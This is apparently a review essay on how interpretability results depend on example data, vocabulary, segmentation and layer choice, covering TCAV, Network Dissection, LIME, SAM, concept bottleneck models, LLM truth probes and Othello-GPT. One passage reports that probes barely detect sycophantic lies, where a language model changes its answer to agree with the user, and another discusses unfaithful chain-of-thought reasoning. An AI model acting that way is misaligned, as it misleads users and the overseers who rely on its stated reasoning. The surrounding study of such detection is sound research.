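Two concept vectors can rank images almost identically and still give opposite TCAV results. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with variances of 1 and 0.001, and two analysts obtain the vectors $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ for "rock". The vectors' ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their variance-weighted cosine is 0.98, so they rank images almost identically. TCAV, however, takes the dot product of each vector with the gradient of the class score, without weighting by variance. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$, the derivatives are 4 and −2,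 so one analyst reports that rocks raise the score and the other that they lower it.

The average of 0.078 may therefore overstate how differently the ADE20k and Pascal vectors classify images, but the difference still matters for TCAV, especially in the layer that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. No non-linear step follows that layer, so a single vector can score only 0 or 1, as in the horse example. Nicolson and colleagues avoid using TCAV in such layers. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than the resulting scores, so their experiment doesn't show how many conclusions would reverse.

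### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining "bedroom" in terms of "bed" suggests that the network detects a bed and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that, for this to work, the concept should be easier to learn than the class. They fitted a linear classifier for each Broden concept on activations from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

Their measure was average precision. With all images ranked by the classifier's score, it takes each image that has the concept, finds what share of the images ranked up to that point have it, and averages these shares. A normalised version treats every concept as equally common, so that rare and frequent ones can be compared. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the bird attributes and 65.9% for the species.

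The concepts that appear in actual explanations are also often harder to learn than the classes they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at ten scene classes explained with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that writes a class as a weighted sum of concept directions. The "bathroom" class scored 43.3%, while its five main concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". All ten classes had at least one main concept that was harder to learn than the class itself.

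They call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation, which is too strong because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a more reliable answer. For example, if five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The comparison is also uneven because the scene scores come from a network trained for that task, while the concept classifiers are linear, use fixed activations and sometimes have just over ten positive examples.

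The result is still evidence against the simple account in which a network reliably detects a toilet and then classifies the scene as a "bathroom". The objection is weaker for "bed", which was one of only four concepts in the 37-concept explanation of a bedroom photograph that were not harder to learn than "bedroom". The result casts doubt mostly on the many minor concepts, such as "sconce" and "ottoman".

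### Entangled concepts in synthetic images

With photographs, nobody knows for certain which concepts a network uses. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every image shows four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations of two or three concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", so a network has to represent all the concepts to classify the images accurately.

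They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and the two vectors were almost as similar as different CAVs for "red" are to each other. The "red" vector also tended to point away from "blue" and "green", because an object can have only one colour. It therefore encodes "not blue" and "not green" as well as "red".

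In the version where only triangles could be red, even the slight similarity was enough to produce the misleading "red" score for "striped triangles". Both the training data and the example images may have contributed to this score. Each positive example of "red" contains four red objects, which in this version are all triangles because the examples use only combinations that occur in the dataset. Adding red squares to the examples would help separate the two sources, although the network would never have seen a red square in training.

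A concept's vector can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. In another version of Elements, some classes depended on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". A vector made from examples with stripes on the left had a high TCAV score for this class, while one made from examples with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. An analyst can use this deliberately to test whether a network is sensitive to location. But if the examples share a position by accident, the analyst may report a result about stripes in one part of the image as if it applied to stripes anywhere.

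### Different layers, different answers

TCAV scores can also conflict between layers, even with the same example images. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer of the Elements network and a negative influence at the next. The classifier used to compute the concept vector was more than 93% accurate at each layer, so its accuracy is no basis for preferring either result. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, while results at earlier layers suggested no effect.

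Part of the reason is mathematical. Let $f$ be the function that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later one. For two vectors to have the same effect on the network, they must satisfy

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every possible $a$. Most networks contain a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 0.5 to an activation of 1 raises the output of this step by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to an activation of −1 leaves it at zero. No fixed $v_2$ matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the condition requires $f$ to be the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats with period $v_1$, which is unlikely in a real network.

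They also measured how much layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class score, from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes on ImageNet. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. Scores were 0.5 or below in 23% and 14% of cases, which means that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the majority. Most single-layer results would therefore hold at another layer, but an analyst who has tested only one layer can't tell whether a particular result would.

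### The melanoma case

Nicolson and colleagues then studied a medical problem modelled on a published skin-cancer study. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, which reached an AUC of 0.91. Their concepts came from a dermatology dataset in which experts had labelled features such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They added three possible shortcuts by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

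Vectors for each medical concept were trained with two negative sets, one of random skin images and one of images without the feature. Classifiers trained with random negatives were right 50–65% of the time, at best slightly better than guessing. With negatives that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, still well below the 80–90% for the three shortcuts.

The "absent" negatives improved accuracy, but they also made the vectors for regular and irregular vessels each other's closest match. These concepts have opposed meanings, so their vectors should point in different directions. Their cosine was 0.11, while the vector for regular vessels had a cosine of zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

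Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negative set, and the difference-of-means formula supports them. If $\mu_r$, $\mu_i$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for regular, irregular and absent vessels, the two vectors are

$$v_r = \mu_r - \mu_0, \qquad v_i = \mu_i - \mu_0$$

If the negative images show no visible vessels, a vector labelled "irregular vessels" is partly a vector for "vessels". To isolate irregularity, an analyst would have to use images of regular vessels as the negatives.

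The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. They were similar with both negative sets, mostly agreed across layers, and were high for irregular features in malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst could easily have reported that the network reasons like a doctor. Nicolson and colleagues rightly decline to interpret either set of scores, because the vectors from random negatives barely detect their concepts and those from "absent" negatives don't seem to represent the concepts they are named after. The two sets of vectors share the same positive images, so the agreement between their scores is not independent confirmation.

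The vector for "dark borders", one of the shortcuts, depended mainly on the top of the image, presumably because the borders in the example pictures were often there. Flipping the examples at random improved the vector's accuracy, but it still relied more on some parts of the image than others. The "ruler" concept appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another, though the two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point.

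### Random variation within one dataset

Some of the differences between two CAVs come from the random draw of the negative set. To test how much a larger set helps, Wenkmann and Garreau trained 50 CAVs for each size of negative set, from 10 to 300 examples, and repeated the procedure ten times. As their proof predicts, the vectors varied less as the set grew. This held in image classifiers, a small income-prediction network, the language models BERT and SmolLM2, and the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. In most of these settings, the TCAV scores did not become steadier with larger sets.

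They also split the same 2,000 random images into different numbers of negative sets and averaged the scores. The variance of the average fell roughly in proportion to the number of sets, which supports their advice to average over many runs.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) apply a similar idea to unit names. They draw 100 new probe datasets from the original one, allowing the same image to appear more than once, and name the unit each time. They then report the smallest group of names that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave steadier names than CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP to match units with words. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection's masks help because they show where in the image a concept is.

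The method also guarantees that the group probably contains the right name, provided that the right concept is in the vocabulary, that it beats every alternative by a clear margin, and that the images are a random sample from a single distribution. Switching from ADE20k to Pascal violates the last assumption. Resampling ADE20k a hundred times could show that "pool table" is a stable name for unit 239 without ever producing "horse".

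### Repeats on language models and newer vision models

The problem appeared in language models before the experiment on scenes. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each of three datasets shared a different pattern, and each pattern would have been a convincing explanation on its own. Sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and sentences from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

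Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activations or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. The study also found that the four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the top-activating sentences in each collection come from different regions and tend to have different subjects.

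Recent work on larger models has focused on a more abstract concept, whether a statement or answer is true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The exception was the pair for two general-knowledge datasets, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well.

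The title slightly overstates the result, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, not a right angle. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) repeated the comparison on other datasets and found lower values. It compared directions for correct answers from a science test, a biology exam and a set of common misconceptions. No pair had a cosine above 0.31 in any of five models, and most pairs were below 0.17.

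Ying and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts or statements about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But they barely beat chance (AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all kinds together performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised directions for truth, and that the training examples determine which ones a probe finds.

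The two sets of results are more similar than the papers' titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the specialised ones, but a probe trained on six datasets failed when tested on the seventh. In both studies, a probe was reliable mainly on the kinds of examples it was trained on, or closely similar ones.

An analyst's conclusion also depends on which direction they find. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while the model compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, while the general one slightly reduced it. Two analysts could therefore each find a direction that detects true statements and call it "truth", but disagree about whether adding it makes the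 model more accurate.

Results for other concepts vary widely. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares probes for the same visual concept trained on different categories of images. These probes were more alike than probes for different concepts, but for an object's orientation their cosine similarity reached only 0.20. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two directions for how honestly a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, one built from contrasting examples and the other from synthetic examples. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in the smaller Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The procedure changed along with the examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

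Some directions hardly depend on the examples. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), vectors for the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 when they were computed from texts in different languages. Accounting for the language direction raised the similarity further. Swapping examples may change a direction less when the two sets differ mainly in one respect that the network represents separately, whereas ADE20k and Pascal differ in many respects.

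By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) kept the examples the same and changed the network. It fine-tuned a language model into 30 personas and trained a new truth probe on each, always with the same four datasets. The new probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original's. Fine-tuning is a modest change and the models differ from those in the other experiments, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a direction may be stable across networks partly because researchers reused the same examples.

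### Does matching the training data solve the problem?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, which makes sense for questions about ordinary behaviour. If photographs of corn fields in the training data rarely contain dogs, an explanation that features dogs does little to show how the network handles typical corn fields.

They also propose a way to measure how well a probe dataset matches a model's training data. They erased the scene classifier's final layer, retrained it on a probe dataset to reproduce the network's original answers, and checked how often the new answers agreed with the originals. They agreed 63.7% of the time with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier and the CUB test images, which should closely resemble its training data, the figure was 89.3%.

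Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of a network a probe dataset can explain. But the original final layer would reproduce its own answers 100% of the time on any images, so the shortfall shows that the probe images don't contain enough information to recover that layer. The images may be the wrong kind, or there may be too few of them. Pascal has about 28 images per scene class and ADE20k about 54, so part of ADE20k's advantage may come from its size.

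Even a perfect match would leave several problems unsolved. CUB is the best-matched of the three datasets, yet it has the widest gap between the learnability of its concepts and that of its classes. In the melanoma case, random and "absent" negatives can both come from suitable skin images, so the analyst still has to choose between them. For a large language model, the training text is so varied that any manageable set of examples covers only a small part of it.

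Matching the example images to the training data can also preserve correlations that an analyst needs to break. In Elements, matched images show red only on triangles, so they can't separate the two concepts. A hospital testing whether its skin-cancer classifier relies on band-aids would have the same problem if nearly all the band-aids in the training photographs were next to benign lesions. A matched probe dataset would yield a "band-aid" vector that also encodes "benign". To separate the two, the hospital would need photographs of band-aids next to malignant lesions, and a matched dataset would contain very few of them.

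## Experiments that change granularity and segmentation

Dividing concepts more coarsely or more finely can change an explanation even when the photographs stay the same and every label is correct. A small example using Network Dissection's IoU score shows how. Suppose a probe dataset contains 100 dog pixels, split equally among ten breeds. One unit fires on all 100, and another fires only on the 10 poodle pixels.

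| The unit fires on | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "poodle" | IoU with each other breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | 100/100 = 1.0 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Only poodles | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 0 |

If the vocabulary contains only breeds, the dog unit scores 0.10 for each of them, and tiny differences between the masks determine which breed it is named after. If the vocabulary contains only "dog", the poodle unit is labeled a "dog" detector, also with a score of 0.10. Both scores pass the cut-off of 0.04, and an analyst can't tell from the score whether the name is too narrow or too broad for the unit.

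If a vocabulary contains $n$ equally represented breeds but not the word "dog", a unit that detects dogs perfectly scores $1/n$ for each breed. With 30 breeds, that score is 0.033, which would be too low for the unit to be labeled.

Listing both "dog" and "poodle" solves this example but not every case, because Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Suppose dogs cover 5% of the total image area and each of the ten breeds covers 0.5%. If a unit responds to every dog but slightly more strongly to poodles, its whole active region can fall on poodles. It then scores 1.0 for "poodle" and 0.5/5 = 0.10 for "dog", so Network Dissection labels it "poodle" even though it responds to all dogs.

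### Cutting images into segments automatically

People drew most of the masks in Broden, but some methods segment images automatically and look for concepts among the segments. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, the best known of these methods.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, gives typical settings. For each class, it takes 50 images and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The cutting algorithm, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into compact patches called superpixels. The tool then computes the network's activations for every segment and groups segments with similar activations into ten clusters. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and TCAV can filter out the meaningless ones. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of such methods, the centre of each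 cluster serves as its CAV.

ACE doesn't need a list of words in advance, but its settings still limit what can become a concept. At 80 segments, the average piece covers 1.25% of the image, so a much smaller detail usually appears only together with its surroundings. The 7,250 pieces for a class always form ten clusters, however many distinctive parts the class has. (Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because their features can split as the dictionary grows.) The ACE paper suggests tuning the segmentation for each class, since natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes, but this requires an analyst to have some idea of how many concepts a class has before seeing the explanation.

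A segment's outline can also affect the result. A standard image classifier expects a full rectangular image, so something has to fill the space around an irregular segment. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, point out that filling it with zeros or a flat colour creates artificial boundaries that contaminate the activations. Segments could then be clustered together partly because of their outlines. ConEx instead passes the segment's mask through the network along with the image and, at each layer, keeps only the activations that come from pixels inside the mask.

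### How far explanations move when the segments change

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't look for concepts, but it also depends on how someone cuts up the image, and researchers have measured the effect. It explains a single prediction by hiding parts of the image. An algorithm cuts the image into $d$ segments, and LIME creates many copies in which a random selection of segments is blank. A list of ones and zeros, $z$, records which segments are visible in each copy. LIME then fits a linear formula to the network's score for the class,

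$$f(x_z) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i$$

giving more weight to copies close to the original. The weight $w_i$ is the importance of segment $i$. A different segmentation changes the variables in this regression, much as a different vocabulary changed the regression for "bedroom".

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested several segmentation algorithms on a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared LIME's most important segment with the area that people had marked as the sign of infection. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.52 with Quickshift, LIME's default, and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. Adjusting Quickshift's settings alone raised its score to 0.89.

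The network was the same throughout, so these differences come from the segmentation. The differences don't show which explanation was right, because people marked the areas they consider relevant and the network may have used something else. Schallner and colleagues also tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap. An analyst who does the same will get explanations that match human expectations more closely, whether or not the network uses what people consider relevant.

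Scanned documents make the problem easier to see, because their most important parts are often small pieces of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with rectangular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

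Consistency in the table below is the rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same image. The insertion score measures how quickly the class score rises as the pieces, all hidden at first, are restored from most to least important. The deletion score measures how high the class score stays as the pieces are hidden in the same order, so a low value is better.

| Pieces | Consistency | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
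|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background piece | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The results of Telnoff and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that segments should follow the structure of a document. A plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores what is on the page, gave the most consistent explanations, while combining text boxes with a fine grid gave less consistent explanations than SLIC did. The number of segments explains this better than their meaning does, since LIME can estimate 16 weights more reliably than several hundred from the same number of perturbed copies.

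Adding the background as a single piece cut the insertion score of the text boxes from 0.76 to 0.18. When the text boxes are the only pieces, LIME can't give any weight to the rest of the page, so the score of 0.76 doesn't rule out that the network also uses the background.

Many documents in this dataset carry an identification code that gives away their type, and other researchers had already found that covering the codes substantially reduces classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. An analyst using superpixels would probably have missed the shortcut in those 10 documents.

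Telnoff and colleagues think this happens because SLIC merges the small code with the background around it. This is doubtful, because hiding the larger segment would also hide the code, so the segment should still get a high weight. SLIC may instead have split the code among several segments, or the regression may have been too noisy to rank so many segments. With SLIC segments, the regression explained an average of 22% of the variation in the network's score, compared with 56% with text boxes. The comparison also covers only the 15 documents in which text boxes had found the code, so it leaves out any in which SLIC ranked the code first and text boxes did not.

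### Segment Anything

*LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that one superpixel can contain parts of different objects. Researchers have therefore used Segment Anything (SAM), a model that Meta trained to outline objects and their parts.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) ran LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with segments from SAM and from four older algorithms. They adjusted the older algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, about 21 per image, so the comparison mostly reflects where the boundaries are. Deleting the segments that LIME marked as important changed the network's prediction for 72 images with SAM, and for 33 to 44 with the other algorithms. Using any of three improved versions of LIME changed the count by no more than two images for any segmentation.

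*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) similarly reports that segmentation and smoothing affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did, among methods that, like LIME, alter parts of an image and observe the output.

SAM's advantage is less clear on other measures. Its explanations covered more of the image than the others, which makes deleting the important parts more likely to change a prediction. When Knab and colleagues kept only those parts, the prediction stayed the same for 77 images with SAM and 79 with Watershed, an older algorithm.

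In a study, 87 online participants preferred the SAM explanations, giving them an average score of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the next best. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the network works. For example, a whole guitar looks like a better explanation than an irregular patch of wood, even if the network relies on the patch.

Their method also lets users choose the granularity. It first scores large segments, such as a car, and can then divide the highest-scoring ones into parts, such as doors and windshields. This saves computation, but a small decisive detail inside a low-scoring segment would never be scored separately. The method also discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels, about 22 by 22, and assigns their area to a neighbouring segment. This could remove the kind of small code that Telnoff and colleagues found.

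Newer methods prompt the segmentation model with text, so they need a vocabulary again. *SAM 3* (2025), Meta's later version, accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus", and Meta trained it on data with 4 million different concept labels. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), CLIP scores each segment's similarity to a list of concepts, and a classifier learns to combine evidence from the segments. The segments are more precise than superpixels, but the method can only describe them with concepts on the list.

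A large vocabulary of concepts doesn't prevent a poor choice among them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes Explain Any Concept, a method that explains predictions using SAM's segments, and notes that someone could misuse it to explain medical images with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, generates a list of attributes for each class and uses a text-guided version of SAM to find them in the images. It then adds a filter, which keeps only the attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object itself. This is meant to keep incidental background out of the explanation, but it could also hide shortcuts that an audit should find. For example, if a bird classifier relies on water in the background, a filter that favours parts of the bird may remove "water" from the explanation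 while the network continues to use it.

### Robots with one kind of foot or ten

Like Nicolson and colleagues with Elements, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues use synthetic images in *Measuring What Matters*, this time of robots. Each robot is either a "Glorp" or a "Drent", depending on its body parts. The main experiment gives each robot a score:

$$s = 6(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,\text{pointy feet} - 3\,\text{knees} - 2\,\text{elbows} - 16.5$$

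Each term written in words is 1 if the robot has that feature and 0 otherwise. A robot with a score well above zero is almost certainly a Glorp, and one with a score well below zero is almost certainly a Drent. The feet come in ten visible subtypes, five pointy and five flat, but only whether they are pointy or flat affects the label.

The researchers trained concept bottleneck models with two vocabularies. The coarse one has seven concepts, including a single concept for pointy or flat feet. The fine one replaces that foot concept with six foot subtypes, for a total of twelve. The training images contain only these six subtypes, so annotators looking at those images would list only these six. The test images contain all ten subtypes equally often, so 40% of the test robots have feet that match no concept in the fine vocabulary.

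| Accuracy | One foot concept | Six foot subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Up to one correct correction per robot | 91.8% | 83.5% |
| All concepts corrected | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| All corrected, foot subtype seen in training | 93% | 92% |
| All corrected, new foot subtype | 91% | 77% |

An ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 88%. A user who corrects the concepts can beat that with the coarse vocabulary, but even a perfect user can't with the fine one, because it lacks concepts the user would need. For a robot with a new kind of foot, all six concepts for feet are correctly marked "absent", so the model can't represent whether the foot is pointy.

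This comparison changes both the granularity and the coverage of the vocabulary, but the last two rows help to separate their effects. With all concepts corrected, the fine vocabulary performs about 1 percentage point worse on robots with familiar feet and 14 points worse on those with new feet. The new feet account for about 5.6 points of the total gap ($0.4 \times 14$) and the familiar feet for about 0.6 ($0.6 \times 1$), so most of the loss comes from the missing subtypes. Granularity and coverage are still related in practice, because a finer list is more likely to leave something out, while a broad concept like "pointy" also applies to a pointy foot that no annotator has seen before.

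A second experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of granularity. It uses a simpler labelling rule, and the data contain only the six listed subtypes, so the fine vocabulary covers every foot. With all concepts corrected, accuracy was 97.3% with one foot concept and 94.1% with six. Accuracy was probably lower with six because four of the subtypes had few examples, each making up only 0.5% of the training sample, or about 19 robots. The coarse concept combines these rare feet with the common ones.

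Corrections helped less when they came from a simulated expert who was right about each concept only 80% of the time. With the coarse vocabulary, they raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert corrected all of them. With the fine vocabulary, accuracy with this expert's corrections was at most 81.8%.

The researchers also tested three bottleneck designs that pass on more information than a single score per concept. None beat the ordinary network with the fine vocabulary, even when every correction was right. One of them, the concept embedding model, represents each concept as a vector, and its vectors contained the missing information. A simple classifier trained on these vectors for robots with new feet could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. The same kind of classifier trained on familiar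 feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the run. The model itself was also trained only on familiar feet, so it made little use of this information.

Leaving out a concept can also look like an improvement. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so the models detect knees no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong constraint, that knees must not count against "Glorp", the model gave knees a weight of zero. Its accuracy without corrections rose because it no longer used unreliable knee predictions, but correcting every concept raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. A developer who checked accuracy only before corrections would have removed the concept that users most needed to correct.

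The benchmark is useful because the researchers wrote the labelling rule and can trace each failure to its cause. They expect a finding to transfer to a real task if the same mechanism operates there, but warn that their accuracy figures may be too high for real data. The size of the effect also depends on their settings. If 4% of the test robots had new feet instead of 40%, the missing subtypes would lower accuracy by about 0.6 points instead of 5.6.

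Real tasks rarely have a known correct granularity. The robots' designers know that only pointy and flat matter, but a doctor may not know whether two kinds of skin marking should count as one. The rule also describes only the labels, so it doesn't show what a trained network has learned. A model could reach 99% if every feature were known, so the ordinary network, at 88%, can't have learned the full rule.

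### Models with several levels of concepts

One response is to include both coarse and fine concepts and tell the model how they relate. In the robot task, a user could then mark a new foot as "pointy" even if none of the subtypes matched. The benchmark didn't test this kind of model, but several recent papers have developed it.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) starts with human-labelled concepts and uses a procedure called Concept Splitting to find more specific sub-concepts within them. Correcting the sub-concepts usually made the model more accurate, although some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Correcting the original concepts worked as well as it does in an ordinary concept embedding model.

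A hierarchy can also keep corrections consistent. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a user can switch off "animal" while "dog" stays on. When a user switches off "animal" in the model from *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model also switches off every concept below it. This saves work if the hierarchy is right. If the hierarchy wrongly places "toy dog" under "animal", correctly switching off "animal" would also switch off "toy dog", even when the image shows one.

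*Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a decision tree and argues that this makes it harder for a model to classify well using meaningless ones. If the concepts are replaced with random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, a flat bottleneck needs a number of them proportional to $d$ to keep the classes separable. A tree with $m$ decision points needs a number proportional to $m \times d$, because each point solves a different problem with its own concepts. This is a reason to expect less leakage from a tree, but it doesn't show that the tree's concepts have the right granularity.

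In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) also use the depth of the network, with a model that learns general concepts in early layers and specific ones in later layers. They note that earlier hierarchical bottleneck models have only two levels and learn both just before the final classification.

The method builds the levels from a table of classes and attributes by grouping classes that share a set of attributes. Dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", while only cats and tigers also share "feline", so the second group is more specific. To match groups to layers, the method clusters the activations at several depths and counts the average number of different classes in each cluster. Layers that mix many classes learn the general attributes, and layers that separate them learn the specific ones.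 A user can then correct concepts at several levels.

The researchers no longer have to choose the levels by hand, but the levels still depend on the classes and attributes in the table. Removing dogs from the example leaves only feline classes, so "feline" moves up to the most general level with "animal" and "vertebrate".

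## Probing studies that compare rival descriptions of the same thing

A finer or coarser vocabulary usually changes how much information the labels contain, as in the robot task. But two descriptions can contain the same information and still lead to opposite conclusions about a network. The best-known case involves the board game Othello.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to that player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

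Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves such as "C5, E6", without a description of the board or the rules. The model has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

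Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On the random network they did barely better than linear probes, so their extra power alone does not explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

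Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% |
| black, white, empty | non-linear | 98.7% |
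| mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% |

Two moves show how the labels differ. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps the black disc on E5 and turns it white.

| Square | After Black plays C5 (White to move) | After White plays E6 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |
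| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |

The disc on C5 keeps its colour but goes from "yours" to "mine", while the disc on E5 changes colour and remains "yours".

To see why this matters for a linear probe, let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If $m$ is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then

$$m = c\,t \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = m\,t$$

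Suppose the network has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$. A linear probe can read $m$ directly, but it cannot read the colour, because the colour is $mt$ and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals $mt$. A non-linear probe can compute the colour. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would also succeed, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on those turns.

The 75% figure fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in these games are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the discs at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe for black and white had therefore learned little or nothing about colour.

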